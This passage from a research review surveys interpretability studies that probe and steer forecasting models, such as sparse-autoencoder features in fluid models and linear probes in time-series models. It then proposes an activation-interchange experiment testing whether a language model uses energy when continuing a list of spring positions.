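Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to shift the timing of a model's forecast of the swirling flow behind a cylinder by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. They found pairs of autoencoder features that rise and fall a quarter-cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating each pair closed 26.1% of the gap to the shifted flow. Adding constants to single features had no effect, and rescaling them or fixing their values made the forecast much worse. A language model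 might represent spring vibrations in a similar way, in which case overwriting a single direction would be the wrong edit. The evidence for steering is modest, though, because Hu and colleagues fitted the rotations to the flow they were trying to match, and chose their settings and measured success on one trajectory.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on what the researcher changed. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined nine forecasting models trained on time series, using pairs of series that differed in only one property, such as slope or frequency. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear probe came within 5% of the best correlation an ideal observer could reach. Yet when the property changed in the input, the forecast typically changed by less than half as much as it should have. Three models encoded the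 slope of a trend almost perfectly, but their forecasts changed in the wrong direction when the slope changed.

Yang and colleagues then calculated a small change to the activations for each series that should produce the right forecast. These changes nearly always worked, but they were nearly orthogonal to the changes that a different input caused, with cosine similarities averaging 0.028 in magnitude. They caution that an effective edit does not establish that the model naturally uses that direction. The same caution applies to any forecasting model studied only by steering.

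Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter model of fluids and similar systems. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) cite Fear and colleagues (2025), who steered Walrus by adding vectors to its activations and claimed causal control of physical concepts in their title. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on one of Walrus's middle layers and compared the features with enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation, but about a tenth of all features exceeded the threshold for chance. That threshold is probably too low, because they set it by shuffling enstrophy, which seems to have destroyed its smooth course over time. Some features picked out the same regions of flow in two simulations at an early time step but not later. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald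 did not intervene on these features, so they did not test whether Walrus uses them, and they leave open whether the inconsistency comes from Walrus or the autoencoder.

### The missing test on a language model

No published study appears to have run the interchange test on a text-trained model that is forecasting springs. Song and colleagues used gradients instead, partly because they were unsure how to construct a steering direction for a continuous quantity. An interchange avoids part of this problem, because the donor provides a definite value and the forecast that should follow can be calculated from mechanics. Chowdhury and colleagues have moved first differences between prompts in Llama 3.1-8B, so the technique works on lists of numbers.

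Llama 3.1-8B would also be better than Qwen3 for the first attempt. It writes each number from 0 to 999 as one token, so a single run gives probabilities for the whole forecast. In Qwen3, the edit would have to keep its effect while the model writes several digits. A single spring would be a better task than the revised three-mass one, which lets a model calculate the third position from the other two.

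In the experiment proposed here, every mass is 1 kg, and stiffness and amplitude vary independently over several thousand prompts. Each displacement $x$ in metres is converted to the whole number nearest to $500 + 400x$. The conversion is the same in every prompt so that amplitude stays visible. Because the mass is fixed, the positions determine the energy. The researcher fits a ridge probe for energy at the last comma, and chooses its layer and penalty based on how they affect interventions in a separate set of prompts.

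Take a target prompt with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre and an amplitude of 0.5 m, whose last reading is 500 as the mass moves outward. Its energy is 0.5 joules, and the next number should be about 540. The last readings of the donors are also 500. The table gives the forecast after the overwrite, depending on what the direction really encodes, if the later layers use it:

| Donor | Energy | Velocity | Amplitude | Frequency, or unused |
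|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spring, twice the amplitude, moving outward (2 J) | 579 | 579 | 579 | 540 |
| Same spring and amplitude, moving back (0.5 J) | 540 | 460 | 540 | 540 |
| Spring four times as stiff, same amplitude, moving outward (2 J) | 579 | 579 | 540 | 540 |

Only a direction that encodes energy should produce forecasts of 579, 540 and 579. Targets moving the other way provide another check, because more energy should lower their forecast from 460 to about 421. The analysis has to treat the two directions of motion separately, or the effects will cancel, as they could have for the pendulum.

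The usual controls use a random direction and shuffled energies. Copying the donor's entire vector as well would show whether the chosen layer and token affect the forecast at all. Overwriting several energy directions together would reduce the risk that redundant copies of the energy hide an effect.

A language model also allows a better positive control, because the researcher can change its task without training a head. After the last comma, the prompt could continue with the earlier question of how far the mass would compress a second spring after breaking loose at the centre. If that spring has a stiffness of 16 newtons per metre, the right answer is 0.25 m for 0.5 joules and 0.5 m for 2 joules. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations in these models, so adding the question would not change the activations at the comma. The representation, the edit and the model's weights would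 be identical in both tasks. The control would require the model to answer directly, without writing out a calculation, and to answer correctly when its activations are not edited.

If the edit changed only the answer to the question, but copying the donor's whole vector also changed the next number, the model would have a usable representation of energy but not use it to continue the list. This outcome is quite likely, because the linear recurrence can continue a spring's motion without energy. If the edit changed both outputs as mechanics predicts, that would be the first strong evidence that a text-trained model uses energy to forecast. If the forecast followed the velocity or amplitude column, that would show that the probe had found a different quantity. If neither output changed, the result would be ambiguous, because the probe could have missed the direction that matters or the model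 could have recovered the energy from other tokens.
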